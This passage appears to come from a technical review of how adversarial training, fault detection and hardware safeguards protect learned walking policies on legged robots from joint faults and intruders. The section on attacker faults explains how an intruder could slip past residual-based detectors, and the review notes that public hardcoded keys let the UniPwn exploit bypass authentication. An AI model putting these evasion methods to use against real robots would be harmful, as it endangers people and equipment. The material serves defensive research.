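According to an appendix, the expected reward doesn't fall if q changes by no more than the policy's latest improvement divided by L, where L measures how sharply the reward drops as attacks become more frequent. This assumes that training never makes the policy worse on average at a fixed q, and nobody has measured L for these robots. The condition still explains why a linear schedule can go wrong, since q keeps rising even after the policy has stopped improving.

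After 1 million steps, the adaptive schedule beat the constant q by 4 to 8 points on all three robots under attack. After 3 million steps, it scored 118.5 on Ant, compared with 117.7 for the linear schedule. The linear schedule harmed normal walking more. On Hopper, its score without errors fell from 95.1 to 76.5 between 1 and 3 million steps, whereas the adaptive schedule finished at 97.5.

This advantage is uncertain. At 2 million steps, the adaptive policy on Hopper scored only 75.0 without errors, so the comparison depends on when training stops. The researchers also chose β and η using the average score on the same three kinds of test that they reported. They give results for the constant q only at 1 million steps, so the larger gains at 3 million may come partly from longer training.

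### The test attacks targeted the old policy

Ayabe and colleagues ran new searches for the tests, so the policies didn't face exactly the multipliers they had practised on. But according to an appendix, they derived the test errors from the original policy, before fine-tuning, so they didn't search for the errors that would hurt the defended policy most. The appendix gives the same scores for the adaptive schedule as the main results, so the main tests almost certainly used the same kind of attack.

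After 3 million steps on the adaptive schedule, Ant scored 118.5 under the test attack but 110.1 under random errors of the same maximum size, so the attack was no longer the worst case. The worst errors must do at least as much damage as the average random error, so this policy's true minimum score is at most about 110, though how far below that is unknown.

On Ant, the fine-tuned policy would therefore score at most 91.6 under the joint errors that are worst for it. The 91.6 applies to an attacker who has a copy of the undefended policy, which is plausible just after a manufacturer releases an update. An intruder with root access could probably copy the current policy from the robot and repeat the search on it.

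A new search might succeed because training against one set of errors can create a weakness to the opposite set. Suppose a joint needs 10 newton-metres and, in training, receives either the torque the policy sends or 30 percent more. The best single compromise is to send 8.7, which delivers 8.7 or 11.3. If an attacker then lowers the torque by 30 percent, the joint gets 6.1 instead of the 7 it would get from the undefended policy.

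The same appendix contains direct evidence that the defence is specialised. The researchers added an attack that chooses a new error at every step, within the same bounds. It makes five small adjustments to the multipliers, each in the direction that most lowers the policy's own estimate of future reward. They tested this attack on policies trained against the fixed multipliers and on policies trained against the changing attack. The scores below are for 3 million steps of fine-tuning, and both test attacks again targeted the original policy.

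| Robot | Attack in the test | No defence | Trained against fixed errors | Trained against changing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Fixed | 13.7 | 81.5 | 69.6 |
| Hopper | Changing | 11.8 | 73.0 | 85.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Fixed | 12.1 | 75.1 | 64.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Changing | 35.2 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| Ant | Fixed | −21.0 | 118.5 | 103.1 |
| Ant | Changing | 72.1 | 49.6 | 97.1 |

The policy trained against a given kind of attack did best under that attack. On Ant, when the errors changed from step to step, the policy trained against fixed errors scored 49.6 points, while the policy with no defence scored 72.1. An engineer who tested the defended policy only against fixed errors would conclude that the defence was excellent and miss this weakness.

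Training against changing errors was a better all-round defence on Ant, but it made HalfCheetah much slower in normal conditions. Without errors, the HalfCheetah policy trained this way scored 70.1, compared with 93.0 for the one trained against fixed errors. Neither defence covers delays or saturated motors, which Ayabe and colleagues leave out because the method would need reformulating. Leaving out saturation is a serious omission for a real robot, because a policy that has learned to compensate for a weak joint by commanding more torque can't do so once the motor is at its limit.

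### Retraining ANYmal

Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence that adversarial training works on a real legged robot, though it concerns false inputs and pushes, not joint errors. After finding that orientation errors of up to 3 degrees could topple ANYmal, they trained its policy further in simulation. They used the learned attacker, including its pushes on the feet, in 5 percent of cases and the usual random disturbances in the rest. They kept the share low because the attacker topples robots so easily that a larger share can make the policy overcautious.

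They then trained new attackers against the retrained policy, which made this an adaptive attack, unlike the tests on Ant. The new attackers failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot, where an operator added further disturbances by hand. The retrained robot also kept its footing on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original policy quickly lost its balance.

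Normal walking suffered very little. The average error in following the requested speed changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on flat ground, rough ground, stairs and stones. Average joint torque rose by 0.42 newton-metres on flat ground and fell by 1.76 on rough ground.

A failed attack is still weaker evidence of robustness than a successful one is of vulnerability. Shi and colleagues note that their attacker tends to settle on one strategy per training run and is not guaranteed to find every weakness. They demonstrated the problem on a simpler simulated policy trained only with pushes from roughly the front and back. The first attacker toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining, it resisted those pushes, but a second attacker toppled it by pushing it to the right. It resisted pushes to both sides better only after a second round of retraining.

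The retraining may also give ANYmal some protection against joint errors. On a leg with a 30 cm shin, a push of 15 newtons on the foot can act on the knee like a torque error of up to 4.5 newton-metres. With the earlier illustrative stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian, that is equivalent to shifting the knee's target by about 0.11 radian. But a push on one foot produces a particular pattern of torques in that leg, whereas an intruder could choose any pattern across all twelve joints.

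### Attacking a humanoid only at weak moments

Zhang and colleagues included joint errors when they trained policies for the Unitree G1. They used the attacker described earlier, which disturbs the joints and the sensor readings together and is penalised for each step in which it interferes.

If an attacker disturbs every step, the policy can learn a cautious gait that suits constant disturbance but works badly without it. The penalty addresses this by favouring an attacker that acts only at vulnerable moments, so the robot does most of its walking undisturbed.

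The attacker network trains for several rounds while the policy network stays fixed, then the policy trains while the attacker stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. The attacker is trained both to lower the policy's future reward and to make the robot unstable, with a separate reward for falls, tilting and rapid rolling or pitching. Zhang and colleagues added this separate reward because an attacker that only minimises the policy's reward may stop improving, and the policy then becomes good at beating a weak opponent.

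As the penalty rose from 0.001 to 0.1, the attacker interfered less often and the resulting dance policy improved. At 10, the attacker had nearly stopped interfering and the policy was worse again. Selective and constant attacks were also compared at four strengths. Policies trained under constant attack lost more performance in undisturbed conditions as the strength grew, and ended up worse than a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization.

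In simulation, the policies trained under selective attack succeeded in 97.4 percent of attempts with random disturbances and 95.7 percent with the learned attack. The policies trained with domain randomization had failed every attempt under the learned attack. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new attacker against the final policy. If they reused the attacker from training, the 95.7 percent figure has the same weakness as the scores on Ant.

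On the real G1 they measured how often the robot crossed difficult ground, with 20 attempts on each kind.

| Training | Slopes | Stairs | Gravel | Sand | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 55% | 45% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Selective attack | 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

Overall, failures dropped from 36 in 100 attempts to 10. In the dance test, the policy trained with domain randomization lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the policy trained under attack completed all 48 seconds. Nobody attacked the real robot in either test, but the results show that training under attack can help with the ordinary differences between a simulator and the real world. This gives manufacturers a reason to do it even if they aren't worried about intruders.

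### Random torque errors on TOCABI

Training without an attacker can provide some of this benefit. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* trained TOCABI, a 1.8-metre humanoid weighing about 100 kg, with random torque errors that depended on what the robot was doing.

The method starts from the equation of motion. A simulator with the wrong masses, friction or contacts predicts the wrong acceleration, and some extra torque at the joints would produce the same error. If a leg has 1 kg more mass than the model assumes, 30 cm out horizontally from the hip, the missing weight is equivalent to a torque error of about 3 newton-metres at that joint. Domain randomization therefore has the same effect as adding torque errors, but only those that the simulator's settings can produce. It can't imitate the springiness of a gearbox if the simulator has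 no setting for it.

To cover more kinds of error, the researchers generated the torque errors with a small, untrained neural network whose weights they drew at random at the start of each walk. Half of the 4,096 simulated robots received these errors, of up to 50 newton-metres per joint, along with forces of up to 80 newtons on the body. The other half walked undisturbed. The researchers found that the robots needed these undisturbed walks to learn a proper gait.

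In 2,048 simulated walks with conditions slightly outside the training range, the new policy succeeded 98.4 percent of the time, compared with 89.5 percent for domain randomization and 77.9 percent for an older method that adds random torque errors unrelated to the robot's state. So adding random torque errors doesn't guarantee robustness, and the form of the errors makes a large difference.

A harder test added a spring to every joint, which had not been part of any policy's training. The target walking speed was 0.8 metres per second. The robot walked at 0.36 with the policy trained with state-dependent errors and at 0.06 with the older method, and it collapsed with two of three policies trained with domain randomization. The real TOCABI robot crossed a gym mat 6 cm thick with every policy trained with state-dependent errors, but fell with every policy trained with domain randomization.

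None of these tests included an attack. Like random multipliers, a random network is unlikely to produce the combination of errors that does the most harm. The experiment is strong evidence about faults and modelling errors, and a policy trained this way would be a sensible starting point for adversarial training. Someone would have to search for damaging torque errors before claiming that the policy resists an intruder.

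### What robustness costs

The experiments differ in how much normal performance a robust policy had to give up. ANYmal lost almost none, and in simulation the G1 followed speed commands slightly better after training under selective attack. On Ant, fine-tuning under attack gave a marginally higher score without errors than fine-tuning without attack. But when Ayabe and colleagues repeated their experiment with different training algorithms, Hopper's score without errors fell from 107.6 to 73.6.

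*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest losses. It compares ordinary training with training under the strongest attack on the sensor readings of four simulated robots. Walker2d, the only one not yet mentioned, has two legs. In the table, each group of three numbers gives the average reward after ordinary training, after training under the strongest attack, and after training with the paper's proposed remedy.

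| Robot | Reward without attack | Lowest reward under six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081, 2,101, 3,684 | 79, 1,001, 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662, 2,095, 4,732 | 336, 1,270, 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048, 1,412, 4,837 | −213, 1,079, 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381, 1,709, 5,024 | −3,107, 1,648, 2,825 |

Training under the strongest attack made all four robots more robust but cut their normal reward by 32 to 72 percent. Li and colleagues argue that robustness and normal reward don't conflict. In theory, if the false readings are too small to change which action is best, one policy is best both with and without the attack. Training fails to find it because it improves the policy in small steps and stops where no small step helps. The strongest attacker lowers the reward of every fragile policy, including many that training would have to pass through to get from a poor robust policy to a good one.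 In a toy problem with two situations and two actions, training got stuck at a bad solution from about a third of the starting policies.

The remedy weakens the attacker during training. The attacker picks the false reading that changes the policy's output most, rather than the one that lowers the reward most, and the policy also gets some practice without attacks. Its reward without attacks came within 7 percent of that from ordinary training on HalfCheetah and Ant, and exceeded it on the other two. Two of the six test attacks used a new attacker trained against each policy, so these tests are harder than the ones on fine-tuned Ant. The attacks still reduced the reward by between a third and two thirds.

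The other experiments fit this explanation fairly well. The defences that only slightly reduced performance without attacks all trained the robot without attacks much of the time. ANYmal was attacked in 5 percent of cases, the G1 at selected moments, and Ant with a probability of 10 percent. Hopper, with a q of 0.5, did worse. Ayabe and colleagues varied the maximum q of the linear schedule and found that more frequent attacks raised every robot's score under attack but lowered its score when there were no errors.

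The theory applies less neatly to joint errors because they change the command the policy should send. A false tilt reading leaves the right command unchanged, so a policy that could disregard it would lose no performance. But if a healthy motor needs a command of 0.5, a motor that delivers 30 percent too much needs 0.385. A policy that can't distinguish the two cases has to compromise, and better training can't remove the resulting loss. If the error is equally likely to be in either direction, no fixed adjustment helps, and the policy can only react once the robot starts to move wrongly.

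The policies on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant choose each command from the robot's present state alone, which gives them little information for telling a faulty joint from a healthy one. TOCABI's policy includes a network with a memory of recent movements. That network was trained to reconstruct information that the real robot can't measure, including the torque errors, which gave the policy some basis for making the distinction.

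## Detecting a bad joint and changing the gait

A robot that could recognise a bad joint quickly could walk normally until a joint failed and only then change its gait, instead of using one compromise gait for both healthy and faulty motors. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 do this for accidental faults, and some have worked on real robots. They are much less convincing as a defence against an intruder, who can read about the detector and work around it.

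### Comparing a joint with its model

Detection software usually uses a model of the robot and the latest commands to predict how a joint should move or what torque should act on it, then subtracts the prediction from the measurement. The difference, called the residual, stays near zero on a healthy joint, apart from noise and model errors. If the residual stays above a threshold for several readings in a row, the software raises an alarm.

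For torques, the model is the robot's equation of motion:

M(q) × dv/dt + C(q, v) × v + g(q) = τₘ + τₑ

Here q is the position of the robot and all its joints, and v is their velocity. M contains the robot's masses and inertias, C contains the forces from its own motion, and g is gravity. The motors should produce the torques τₘ, and τₑ is everything else that acts on the robot. Solving for τₑ requires the acceleration, which the robot would have to calculate from the change between two noisy speed readings. At 50 readings a second, an error of 0.05 radian per second in one reading becomes an error of 2.5 radians per second squared in the acceleration.

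A disturbance observer avoids this by working with the momentum, p = M(q) × v. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, built one for the Unitree G1 humanoid. It calculates

τ̂ = z + K × p

dz/dt = −K × (β + τₘ + τ̂)

where τ̂ is the estimate of τₑ, z is a running value that the observer updates, K is the gain, and β collects the known effects of motion and gravity. Put together, the two lines give

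dτ̂/dt = K × (τₑ − τ̂)

so the estimate moves towards the true disturbance at a rate proportional to the remaining gap. The idea is at least as old as 2003, when A. De Luca and R. Mattone used momentum to detect failed actuators.

To test the observer, Lyu and colleagues added known torques to both shoulders, the left elbow and the waist while the G1 walked at 0.8 metres per second. In simulation, the estimates followed the added torques closely. On the real robot, they showed when each torque began and which was larger, but with bigger errors, which the researchers attribute to friction and an imperfect motor model. The system gives the policy these estimates as an extra input rather than raising an alarm, and they helped the robot carry uneven loads. With a 4 kg weight in one hand, more than in training, the G1 leaned away from the load and walked fairly straight, while under a policy without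 the estimates, the weight pulled it to one side.

A bad joint is harder to detect in the legs than in the arms or waist, because τₑ also includes the torque from the ground pushing on the feet. If a foot carries 245 newtons and that force passes 10 cm from the knee, the ground contributes about 25 newton-metres at the knee. Shifting the knee's target by 0.1 radian, as in the earlier example, changes the torque by only 4 newton-metres. An observer without an estimate of the ground force can't easily separate the two effects.

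A neural network can also learn the prediction from data. *Contrastive Forward Prediction Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Legged Robots* describes a quadruped controller with a model that predicts the robot's next state. The controller uses the prediction error to correct its commands when a joint is damaged. *Enhancing Robustness of Locomotion Policy for Quadrupedal Robot With Deep Disturbance Observer* (2025) replaces the hand-written observer with a learned one.

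### False alarms against delay

Suppose a detector checks twelve joints 50 times a second, and the noise in each residual follows a bell curve. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a healthy robot's residuals exceed it in 0.27 percent of checks, which is about 1.6 false alarms per second. If the detector waits for three high readings in a row from the same joint, which takes an extra 0.04 seconds, and the readings are independent, the rate drops to about one false alarm per day of continuous walking. Real readings aren't independent, because a hard footfall or a sticky gearbox can distort several in a row, so the engineer has to raise the threshold or wait longer.

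In an observer, the gain K controls the same trade-off. The term K × p multiplies any error in the measured speed by K, so a faster observer is also noisier. On the real G1, Lyu and colleagues used K = 3 per second, followed by a filter that suppresses variations faster than about one per second. With those settings, the estimate of a sudden, constant disturbance is less than a tenth of the true value after 0.2 seconds and takes about half a second to reach half of it. They acknowledge that the observer responds late to pushes and footfalls.

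Half a second is a long time for a robot that has begun to fall. A body balanced on one foot tips like a broom standing on its handle. If its centre of mass is at height h and starts a distance x₀ outside the foot, with no correction it moves to

x = x₀ × cosh(t / √(h/g))

where g is here the acceleration of gravity. For a height of 0.7 metres, the square root is 0.27 seconds. A centre of mass that starts 3 cm outside the foot is therefore about 10 cm outside it half a second later, and the robot needs a large, quick step to save itself. So this observer, as tuned for hardware, suits steady loads much better than sudden joint failures.

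A network trained to recognise particular faults can be faster because it doesn't have to wait for an estimate to settle. In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained one for a Unitree Go2 quadruped with an arm on its back. In a test with a new joint fault every second, it identified the faulty joint about 0.05 seconds after each fault began, or within two or three control steps. That is probably soon enough to help, since a foot stays on the ground for longer.

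### Policies that infer the fault themselves

Once a joint fails, the robot needs a different gait. One approach is to give the policy a short history of sensor readings and commands and let it learn to respond without explicitly identifying the fault. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used an early version of this approach in *Saving the Limping*. They trained a teacher policy and a student policy in simulation with joints that locked, then ran the resulting controller on a physical quadruped without further tuning.

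*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini et al., 2026) applies the approach to Kyon, a 68 kg quadruped. Heavy robots have less spare torque than small ones and can't recover by stepping very quickly. During training, a second network, which scores the policy, is told which joint is faulty. It compresses this and other information hidden from the policy into 32 numbers. The policy learns to reproduce those numbers from its last three sets of readings, which are all it has on the robot.

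The policy also chooses how fast to step:

steps per second for each leg = 1.25 + 1.25 × a

where a is an additional output of the network. At a = 0.4, for instance, the rate rises from 1.25 to 1.75. This rate sets the rhythm of a reference gait, and the policy earns reward for matching it, except with the faulty leg. Gravina and colleagues avoided rewards that prescribe what to do with that leg, because an injured leg can sometimes still help.

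Training started with motors at 25 percent of their normal torque. Each time the robot followed its commands well enough with a weak joint, the next fault at that joint was 1.25 percentage points worse, so it took twenty successes to reach a dead motor. The researchers then tested 1,024 simulated robots on stepped terrain, cutting the power to one random joint after five seconds. Knee failures were generally the hardest. They often led to a three-legged gait, whereas a robot with a dead hip motor could still use the leg.

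A policy given two successive sets of readings did much better than one given a single set, and longer histories added little. Gravina and colleagues conclude that one step of change is enough to infer the hidden information. But some of the gain may be unrelated to faults, because their policy receives joint angles but not joint speeds, and calculating a speed requires two successive angles.

The policy kept the real Kyon walking on flat ground after its rear left knee lost power. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, and all the stair and ramp tests were simulated. The result shows that the method can work on a heavy robot, but not how often it fails.

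### Policies that receive an estimate of joint health

The alternative is to train a separate estimator that identifies the bad joint for the policy. DreamFLEX, a 2025 quadruped controller, estimates which joints are faulty and adjusts its walking policy on rough ground accordingly. Gravina and colleagues object that DreamFLEX penalises the robot for touching the ground with an impaired leg and encourages a constant stepping rate, which may rule out better ways to limp.

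Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *AcL*, accepted that restriction and used it to handle more faults at once. They trained a separate teacher policy for each of eleven cases: normal walking, faults in any one of the four legs, and faults in any of the six pairs of legs. The teachers for faulty legs learned to lift them off the ground. A single student policy then learned from all the teachers, with an encoder that classifies the fault as a four-digit binary code.

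The student doesn't have to copy its teachers exactly. If a is the student's command and a* is the teacher's, two of its rewards are

exp(−‖a − a*‖) and exp(cosine of the angle between a and a*)

The first rewards commands close to the teacher's. The second depends only on the pattern across the joints, so a student that moves the right joints in the right proportions scores well even if all its movements are too small. This helped early in training, especially for walking with two bad legs, which requires large movements the student can't yet make.

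The final policy covers up to four dead joints in one or two legs. Xu and colleagues tested faults in one and two joints on a real Go2 by setting the joints' torques to zero. The robot switched to a limp, kept an unattached load steady on its back, and returned to a normal gait when the joints worked again.

In FT-WBC, the estimator gives each of the twelve leg joints a probability of being faulty, based on the last few readings. A second module uses these probabilities to change the robot's posture. If the arm reaches forward and to the right while the front right leg is weak, the module limits how far the robot leans that way, because leaning would put the weight on a leg that can't carry it. In one simulated test with the front left knee at a quarter of its torque, the posture change cut that leg's share of the weight from 31 to 20 percent.

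Zhong and colleagues ran 1,000 randomised trials in simulation. The table shows how often the robot avoided a fall when one joint produced no torque.

| Dead joint | No fault handling | Without the estimator | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front left knee | Failed immediately | 35.1% | 67.2% |
| Rear left knee | Failed immediately | 37.4% | 68.8% |
| Front right thigh | 39.4% | 55.2% | 84.3% |
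| Rear left thigh | 42.1% | 58.7% | 86.5% |
| Front left hip | 45.3% | 62.4% | 88.1% |
| Rear right hip | 50.2% | 66.3% | 89.8% |

In these tests, the posture module had access to the true fault even without the estimator, so the gain comes from giving the leg policy information about the fault. With a dead knee, the robot still fell about a third of the time when using the full system.

The real robot had to pick an object off the ground and place it on tables 50, 75 and 90 cm high, with 20 attempts per height for each type of fault. It stayed up in 59 of 60 attempts with a weakened joint, 55 of 60 with a dead one and 50 of 60 with a locked one, even though the training included no locked joints. The worst result was 14 out of 20, for a locked joint at the highest table. These are among the best hardware figures for the systems here. But the examples put each type of fault in a different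 joint, so the results don't show that locking is worse than losing power. The robot also didn't have to use its arm while walking.

A yes-or-no estimate can't show that a motor still works at half strength. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) estimate a health value between 0 and 1 for each joint from the last ten readings and commands. They simulated a Go2 and the two-legged Cassie under 1,840 combinations of one to eight degraded joints on each kind of ground. The table gives the average reward over a whole walk.

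| Robot and ground | Normal training | Trained with faults | Trained with faults and health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, flat | 12.37 | 18.22 | 36.07 |
| Go2, rough | 18.01 | 20.46 | 27.88 |
| Cassie, flat | 14.89 | 16.86 | 52.14 |
| Cassie, rough | 16.94 | 20.57 | 38.29 |

Training with faults helped only a little unless the policy also received the health estimate. This is good evidence, at least in simulation, that detecting faults works better than relying on a single compromise gait.

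The faults themselves are less realistic than the numbers suggest. On both robots, the simulator multiplies the distance between the joint's target and its normal standing angle by the health value h:

target angle = standing angle + scale × h × command

At h = 0, the PD controller still holds the joint firmly at its standing angle, whereas a joint that has lost power would hang limp. The experiment therefore tests joints that move too little, but provides almost no evidence about joints that can't carry a load.

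### Why two-legged robots have less room to limp

When a quadruped loses the use of a leg, changing its posture is as important as changing its steps. It can stand on its other three feet only if its centre of mass is above the triangle they form. Suppose a 50 kg robot with its weight exactly in the middle lifts its front left foot. The centre of mass is then on the edge of the triangle, above the line from the front right foot to the rear left. Those two feet carry 245 newtons each and the rear right foot carries nothing. If the robot shifts its body a fifth of the way towards the rear right foot, that foot carries 98 newtons and the other two carry 196 each, and the robot can stand safely.

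A four-legged robot with one bad leg still has to lift one of its three good legs to walk, which leaves two feet on the ground or sometimes one. When Kyon limped with a dead knee, it alternated between two supporting legs and one, so at times a single leg had to carry the robot's full weight of 667 newtons, twice its share in a trot. Changing the gait won't help if the motors in the good legs can't supply the torque this requires.

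A biped with a disabled leg must stand on that leg whenever it steps with the good one. A locked knee can serve as a stiff prop, but a limp knee folds unless the robot can keep it straight against an end stop or balance the load directly over it. A biped also has less time to react than a quadruped, because it has no second pair of feet about to land.

Fault-tolerant walking is newer on two legs than on four. *TOLEBI* (2026) trained the humanoid TOCABI in simulation with joint locking, power loss and external disturbances, and added a module that classifies the condition of the joints while the robot walks. Its developers tested it in simulation and on the real robot, and believe it is the first such learning framework for bipeds. The work shows that a biped can keep walking with some joint faults, but not that a humanoid could stay upright as often as a quadruped does when a knee fails mid-stride.

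In the health-estimation experiments, the estimates may also have helped the Go2 more than Cassie. The policy with health estimates earned more reward than the normally trained policy in 94.3 percent of the fault combinations on the Go2 and 84.2 percent on Cassie. However, the two robots had separately trained policies, and the comparison did not count falls.

### When the fault is an attacker

An intruder, unlike a worn gearbox, can choose errors that the detector misses. The simplest way is to stay below the threshold. If the alarm sounds at 5 newton-metres, an error of 4 on one joint never triggers it, however long it lasts. If the software checks each joint separately, errors of 4 on all twelve joints at once don't trigger it either. The strongest attacks on the simulated quadruped Ant combined errors across joints in this way. An engineer could add up the residuals across the joints,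 but a quadruped's legs strike the ground several times a second, and each strike disturbs several residuals together, so normal walking could also raise the total.

An attacker can also evade a detector that responds only to persistent errors. A detector that needs three high readings in a row will miss an attacker who repeatedly disturbs the joint for two readings and pauses for the third, even though the joint is wrong two thirds of the time. Smoothing the residual catches some of these attacks but makes the detector slower.

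An intruder can also keep moving the attack from one joint to another. If the attack moves every 0.1 seconds and the estimator takes 0.05 seconds to find the bad joint, the policy spends half its time compensating for a joint that now works. None of the training described above prepares a policy for this. The faults in AcL changed every 300 simulation steps, and Kyon's lasted until the end of the episode. Zhang, Wang and Zuo normally kept theirs fixed for the whole walk, and leave faults that vary over time to future work.

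Their health values also stop at 1, which represents a healthy joint. The best attack on Ant made six joints too strong, equivalent to health values above 1.3. An estimator limited to values from 0 to 1 can't represent that attack, so at best it would report those joints as healthy.

The detector may help the attacker. A brief disturbance or a few false readings could make the estimator report a fault in a healthy leg. A robot that has learned to lift a faulty leg could then lift the healthy one, leaving it on three legs before the main attack began. Nobody seems to have tried this on a legged robot, but the risk follows from how AcL's teachers learned to walk. A wrong diagnosis during normal operation could also make the robot lift a healthy leg, which is another reason to keep false alarms rare.

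To detect an attack that alters a joint's commands, a detector must calculate its residual from the policy's original command. ADAPT calculates the expected torque with an ideal model of the motor's controller. Suppose an intruder shifts a joint's target by 0.1 radian on its way to the motor. If the detector uses the original target, the extra 4 newton-metres of torque appear as a disturbance. If it uses the altered target, the expected torque already includes the extra 4 newton-metres, and the residual stays near zero. A detector designed for broken motors could reasonably use either target.

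Even with the right copy, the observer can miss false encoder readings. If an encoder reads 0.05 radian too high, like the tampered one described earlier, the observer uses the same false angle as the PD controller, so it predicts the same loss of torque and detects no fault. The only remaining clue is a small error in the observer's gravity calculation, which also uses the false angle. For a freely swinging 1 kg shin with its centre of mass 15 cm from the knee, that error is less than 0.1 newton-metre. Other sensors might expose the false reading, because the angles of the legs on the ground have to agree with the tilt of the body. That check works only if the intruder hasn't falsified those readings as well.

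### How many false readings a system can tolerate

Control theory has an exact answer to that question for simpler machines. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, asked when a computer can work out the true state of a system if an attacker can set some of its sensor readings to any value. They consider systems of the form

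x(t + 1) = A × x(t)

y(t) = C × x(t) + e(t)

where x is the state and y contains the readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes, C describes what each sensor measures, and e is the attacker's addition, which is nonzero only for the attacked sensors. The defender knows A and C but not which sensors are under attack.

Each possible difference z between two states would show up in a certain number of sensors over T readings. The computer can recover the true state despite q attacked sensors if and only if that number is greater than 2q for every nonzero z. Suppose four sensors can tell state 1 from state 2, and two of them indicate each state. Either pair could be under attack, so no method can decide between the states. With five sensors, two attacked ones would always be outnumbered by the other three. Recovery therefore requires that the attacker control fewer than half of the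 sensors, and the limit is often much lower because some differences show up in only a few of them. If a change in one knee angle affected only that knee's encoder and three gyroscope readings, the system could tolerate one false reading out of those four.

Fawzi and colleagues also extend their method, and some of their results, to attacks on actuators. They point out that ordinary fault detection tends to use a separate residual for each kind of failure. This is manageable if joints fail one at a time, but an attacker can target twelve joints in 4,095 combinations.

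Nearly all of the theorem's assumptions fail for a walking robot. Its equations are nonlinear, and they change abruptly whenever a foot lands, lifts or slips. A linear approximation may hold for a single stance, but at 50 readings per second, a 0.15-second stance provides only seven or eight. The theorem also assumes exact knowledge of the system and no noise. The basic result requires the defender to know the commands that reach the motors, but in a joint attack the attacker has changed those commands.

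The set of attacked sensors must also stay the same. Fawzi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. That is reasonable for a power grid or a chemical plant, where an intruder might have to break into each device separately. On a legged robot, all the encoder readings typically pass through the locomotion computer. An intruder with root access there can falsify any or all of them, and can change the selection 50 times a second. Adding two spare encoders to each knee would protect against one broken or miscalibrated encoder, but if the same compromised program reads all three, the intruder can make their readings agree.

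## Safeguards outside the learned policy

Robust training, fault detection and gait adaptation can't protect a robot once an intruder controls the computer that runs them or the link from that computer to the motors. Protection then has to come from something the intruder can't change, such as the motor drives, a second computer or a fence.

### Limits in the motor drive

The drive is the last component that can stop a bad command. It can cap a joint's torque by capping the current, slow a joint that moves too fast, and reduce power when the motor gets hot. According to *SafeMind* (2026), which presents a control method for quadrupeds, learned policies may exceed torque limits in conditions unlike their training. Drive limits are therefore useful even without an attacker. These limits also make it harder for an intruder to burn out a motor or make a limb thrash at full power, provided the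 main computer can't raise them.

Torque caps do little to keep the robot upright. Suppose a knee motor can produce 45 newton-metres and the knee needs 20 in mid-stride. If an intruder shifts the knee's target by 0.15 radian, at a stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian, the torque changes by 6 newton-metres, or 30 percent. The joint then produces 14 or 26 newton-metres, depending on the direction of the shift, and both are far below the motor's maximum. A cap low enough to block 26 would also stop the knee from producing the 35 or 40 it may need to catch a stumble, and no cap can detect that 14 is too little, because a cap only limits high torque.

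Speed and temperature limits are no better at catching this. A knee that folds by 1 radian in 0.4 seconds reaches about 5 radians per second if it speeds up steadily. A healthy knee that swings half a radian either way twice a second exceeds 6 radians per second, so a speed limit that allows this swing would also allow the fold. An error can do damage in a fraction of a second, before the motor's temperature changes much.

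A limit can cause a fall if the drive enforces it by shutting down the overloaded motor, because the joint then goes limp in mid-stride. An attacker could trigger this on purpose. In one simulation by Shi and colleagues, false inputs alone pushed a knee motor past its torque limit. The drive can often hold the torque at the maximum for a moment instead, which is safer than switching the motor off. According to *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), joint actuators can often withstand three to five times their rated continuous torque for short periods.

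### Authenticated commands and signed firmware

A drive can also check where a command came from. In a common scheme, the locomotion computer and the drive share a secret key. The computer calculates a short code from the key, the command and a message counter, and sends the code with the command. The drive repeats the calculation and discards the command if the codes differ. An intruder without the key can't produce a valid code, and the counter lets the drive reject a recorded command that is sent again. This would block an intruder who can only add false joint commands to the network.

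The key has to be secret and different on every robot. According to IEEE Spectrum, UniPwn got past an authentication check because the robots accepted anyone who encrypted the word "unitree" with keys that were built into the firmware and already public.

Authentication takes some computing time. Sabouri lists ASCON, an encryption standard for small processors, at 188 kilobits per second with a delay of under a millisecond. A drive that receives 500 commands of 16 bytes each second and sends back as much data has to process 128 kilobits per second, which is within that speed. A delay of a millisecond is negligible when a new target arrives every 20 milliseconds, but it would take up half the cycle of a 500 Hz loop that sends torques from the main computer. According to Sabouri, nobody has tested these lightweight methods on robotic workloads.

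The drive also needs a fallback for when a command fails authentication. It can hold the last valid target for a few milliseconds, but a walking robot soon needs a new one. An intruder who can corrupt genuine messages but not forge them can therefore still freeze a joint. Authentication also does not stop an intruder with root access to the locomotion computer, because that computer holds the key and will sign whatever the intruder sends.

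Signed firmware protects the robot's software. The manufacturer calculates a fingerprint of each release and signs it with a private key. When the robot starts or installs an update, a small program that nobody can alter checks the signature and blocks changed code. This check addresses one danger of UniPwn. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could hide a program in the robot's start-up routine and disable further firmware updates.

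Each drive must check its own firmware to stop tampered versions from running. If only the main computer checks software, someone in a repair shop can still connect a cable to a drive and change its firmware. Program signatures don't cover calibration values or policy weights unless the manufacturer signs those too. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the robot must also block downgrades. Signatures don't prevent an intruder from exploiting a flaw in genuine software and changing commands in memory until the next restart.

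Signing also has a drawback for owners, because locked firmware stops them from fixing flaws themselves when the manufacturer is slow to do so. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that with Unitree's robots "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

### A separate controller that can take over

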